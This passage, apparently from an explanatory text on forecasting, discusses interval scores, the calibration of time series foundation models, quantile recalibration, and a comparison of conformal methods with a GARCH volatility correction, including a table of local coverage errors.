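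An interval that adapts to the current volatility also gets a better score. In the earlier example of calm and volatile periods, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, a fixed range of ±3.30 covered 95% of errors overall. Its average score is about 8.3. A forecaster who knows the current period and uses ±1.96 when it is calm and ±3.92 when it is volatile also gets 95% coverage overall, but with a lower average score of about 7.0.

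A good score doesn't prove that the stated probabilities are right. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that such scores combine calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, with the narrowness of the forecast distribution. On their blood glucose data, an ARIMA model had the best result on a related score, but its probabilities were not the best calibrated. A forecaster should therefore check coverage as well as the score.

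### Calibration of foundation models

Time series foundation models are large pretrained forecasters like TimesFM-3. Most produce quantiles as well as a point forecast. Adler and colleagues tested five such models, along with ARIMA and N-BEATS, an older kind of neural network, on six datasets. For each of nine predicted quantiles, from 10% to 90%, they compared the quantile's level with the share of outcomes that fell below it. For the foundation models, the average gap was generally close to or below 5 percentage points on every dataset except the one of patent counts, where all the methods did badly. ARIMA and N-BEATS were less accurate, and their intervals tended to be too wide.

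That can be consistent with the evidence that ARIMA intervals are too narrow, because Adler and colleagues averaged over intervals from 20% to 80%. If errors have heavy tails, normal intervals at these levels can be too wide even when the 99% interval is too narrow, as in the earlier comparison of the normal and Laplace distributions.

The foundation models did worse on long forecasts that they had to build in blocks, treating each block of forecasts as data for the next. All models that worked this way gave intervals that were too narrow. With one common technique and blocks of 16 or 32 steps, average coverage was often more than 15 percentage points too low.

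Average coverage can also hide errors that cancel, as it did for TimesFM-3 in the earlier simulation. If an 80% interval covers 90% of outcomes one step ahead and 70% twelve steps ahead, its average coverage across the two horizons is still 80%. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) measures this effect for 14 models on 55 combinations of dataset and sampling frequency. The average gap between predicted and observed quantile levels ranged from 4.8 to 14.7 percentage points across models when the study combined all horizons, and from 7.8 to 16.8 points when it measured each horizon separately. The worst model, Sundial, gave 80% intervals that covered only 40% of outcomes.

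Ten of the 14 models had combined gaps of 4.8 to 6.4 points, similar to the results of Adler and colleagues. The conclusion is less favourable largely because the measures are stricter. Some errors depended on the forecast. When one model predicted high air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When another predicted congested traffic, 29% of actual speeds exceeded its 90% quantile. In both cases, the overall figures looked acceptable because other forecasts had errors in the opposite direction.

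A forecaster can partly correct such models without retraining them. If only 5% of past outcomes fell below the model's 10% quantile and 10% fell below its 17% quantile, the forecaster uses the 17% quantile as the new 10% quantile. The study fitted corrections of this kind to the earliest 20% of forecasts and tested them on the rest. On Seattle traffic data, they raised the coverage of one model's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%. Across all models, the gap for combined horizons fell by 37%, but the average gap at separate horizons fell by only 19%. The same correction applies to every forecast, so it can't widen the intervals at one horizon and narrow them at another.

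Learning the corrections from randomly chosen forecasts instead of the earliest ones reduced the combined gap in the study by 67%. Random selection makes the forecasts used for the correction resemble those used for the test, much as exchangeability would. A real forecaster can learn only from the past, so the 37% is the relevant figure.

### Correcting for volatility

Cho and Matteson compared conformal methods with a GARCH correction. They used three foundation models to forecast bike rentals, river flow, electricity demand and nitrogen dioxide levels up to 16 steps ahead. Their correction divides each past error by the spread the foundation model predicted, and fits a GARCH-type model to the results. If recent errors are large relative to the predicted spread, it widens the next interval.

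To measure how steady the coverage was, they calculated it over every run of 100 consecutive forecasts and took the root mean squared difference from the intended 80%. The table shows this local error, in percentage points, for the model Chronos at horizons of one to four steps. Quantile tracking is related to adaptive conformal inference and directly adjusts the interval's width after each hit or miss. SPCI, another conformal method, predicts the quantiles of the next error from recent errors.

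| Series | Model's own intervals | Adaptive conformal | Quantile tracking | SPCI | GARCH correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 7.9 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 5.1 |
| Colorado River flow | 8.9 | 19.2 | 17.7 | 17.1 | 6.2 |
| Electricity demand | 8.0 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 13.3 | 5.7 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 8.0 | 15.7 | 10.2 | 15.9 | 6.4 |

If each interval had an independent 20% chance of missing, coverage over 100 forecasts would vary with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so even perfect intervals would not score zero. The GARCH correction came fairly close to 4 points.

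Adaptive conformal inference covered between 79.5% and 80.4% of outcomes overall on these four series, almost exactly as intended, but its local coverage errors were larger than those of the model's own intervals. A method can therefore achieve its guaranteed long-run coverage and still be unreliable for months at a time.

One reason is that adaptive conformal inference and quantile tracking respond only to whether an outcome missed the interval. Quantile tracking, for example, widens the interval by the same amount after a narrow miss as after a huge one. GARCH uses the squared error, so a huge error has a much larger effect than a small one. Cho and Matteson prove that if the volatility jumps far enough and the first error afterwards is correspondingly large, the GARCH interval is closer to the correct width at the next step. In further tests, neither conformal method consistently came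 close to the GARCH correction, even at its best adjustment rate.

The GARCH correction had the smallest local error in 34 of 36 comparisons, which spanned all four series, three models and three groups of horizons. Quantile tracking did better than SPCI in 32 of the 36, although Cho and Matteson describe SPCI as the best of the conformal methods on this measure. The GARCH correction sometimes widened the intervals. For the bike rentals in the table, the corrected intervals had a median width 6% greater than the model's own and covered 82% of outcomes.

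The advantage was smaller for 95% intervals at longer horizons, especially for river flow. GARCH forecasts of the variance return to the long-run average after several steps, and the ends of a 95% interval depend more on the assumed shape of the tails.
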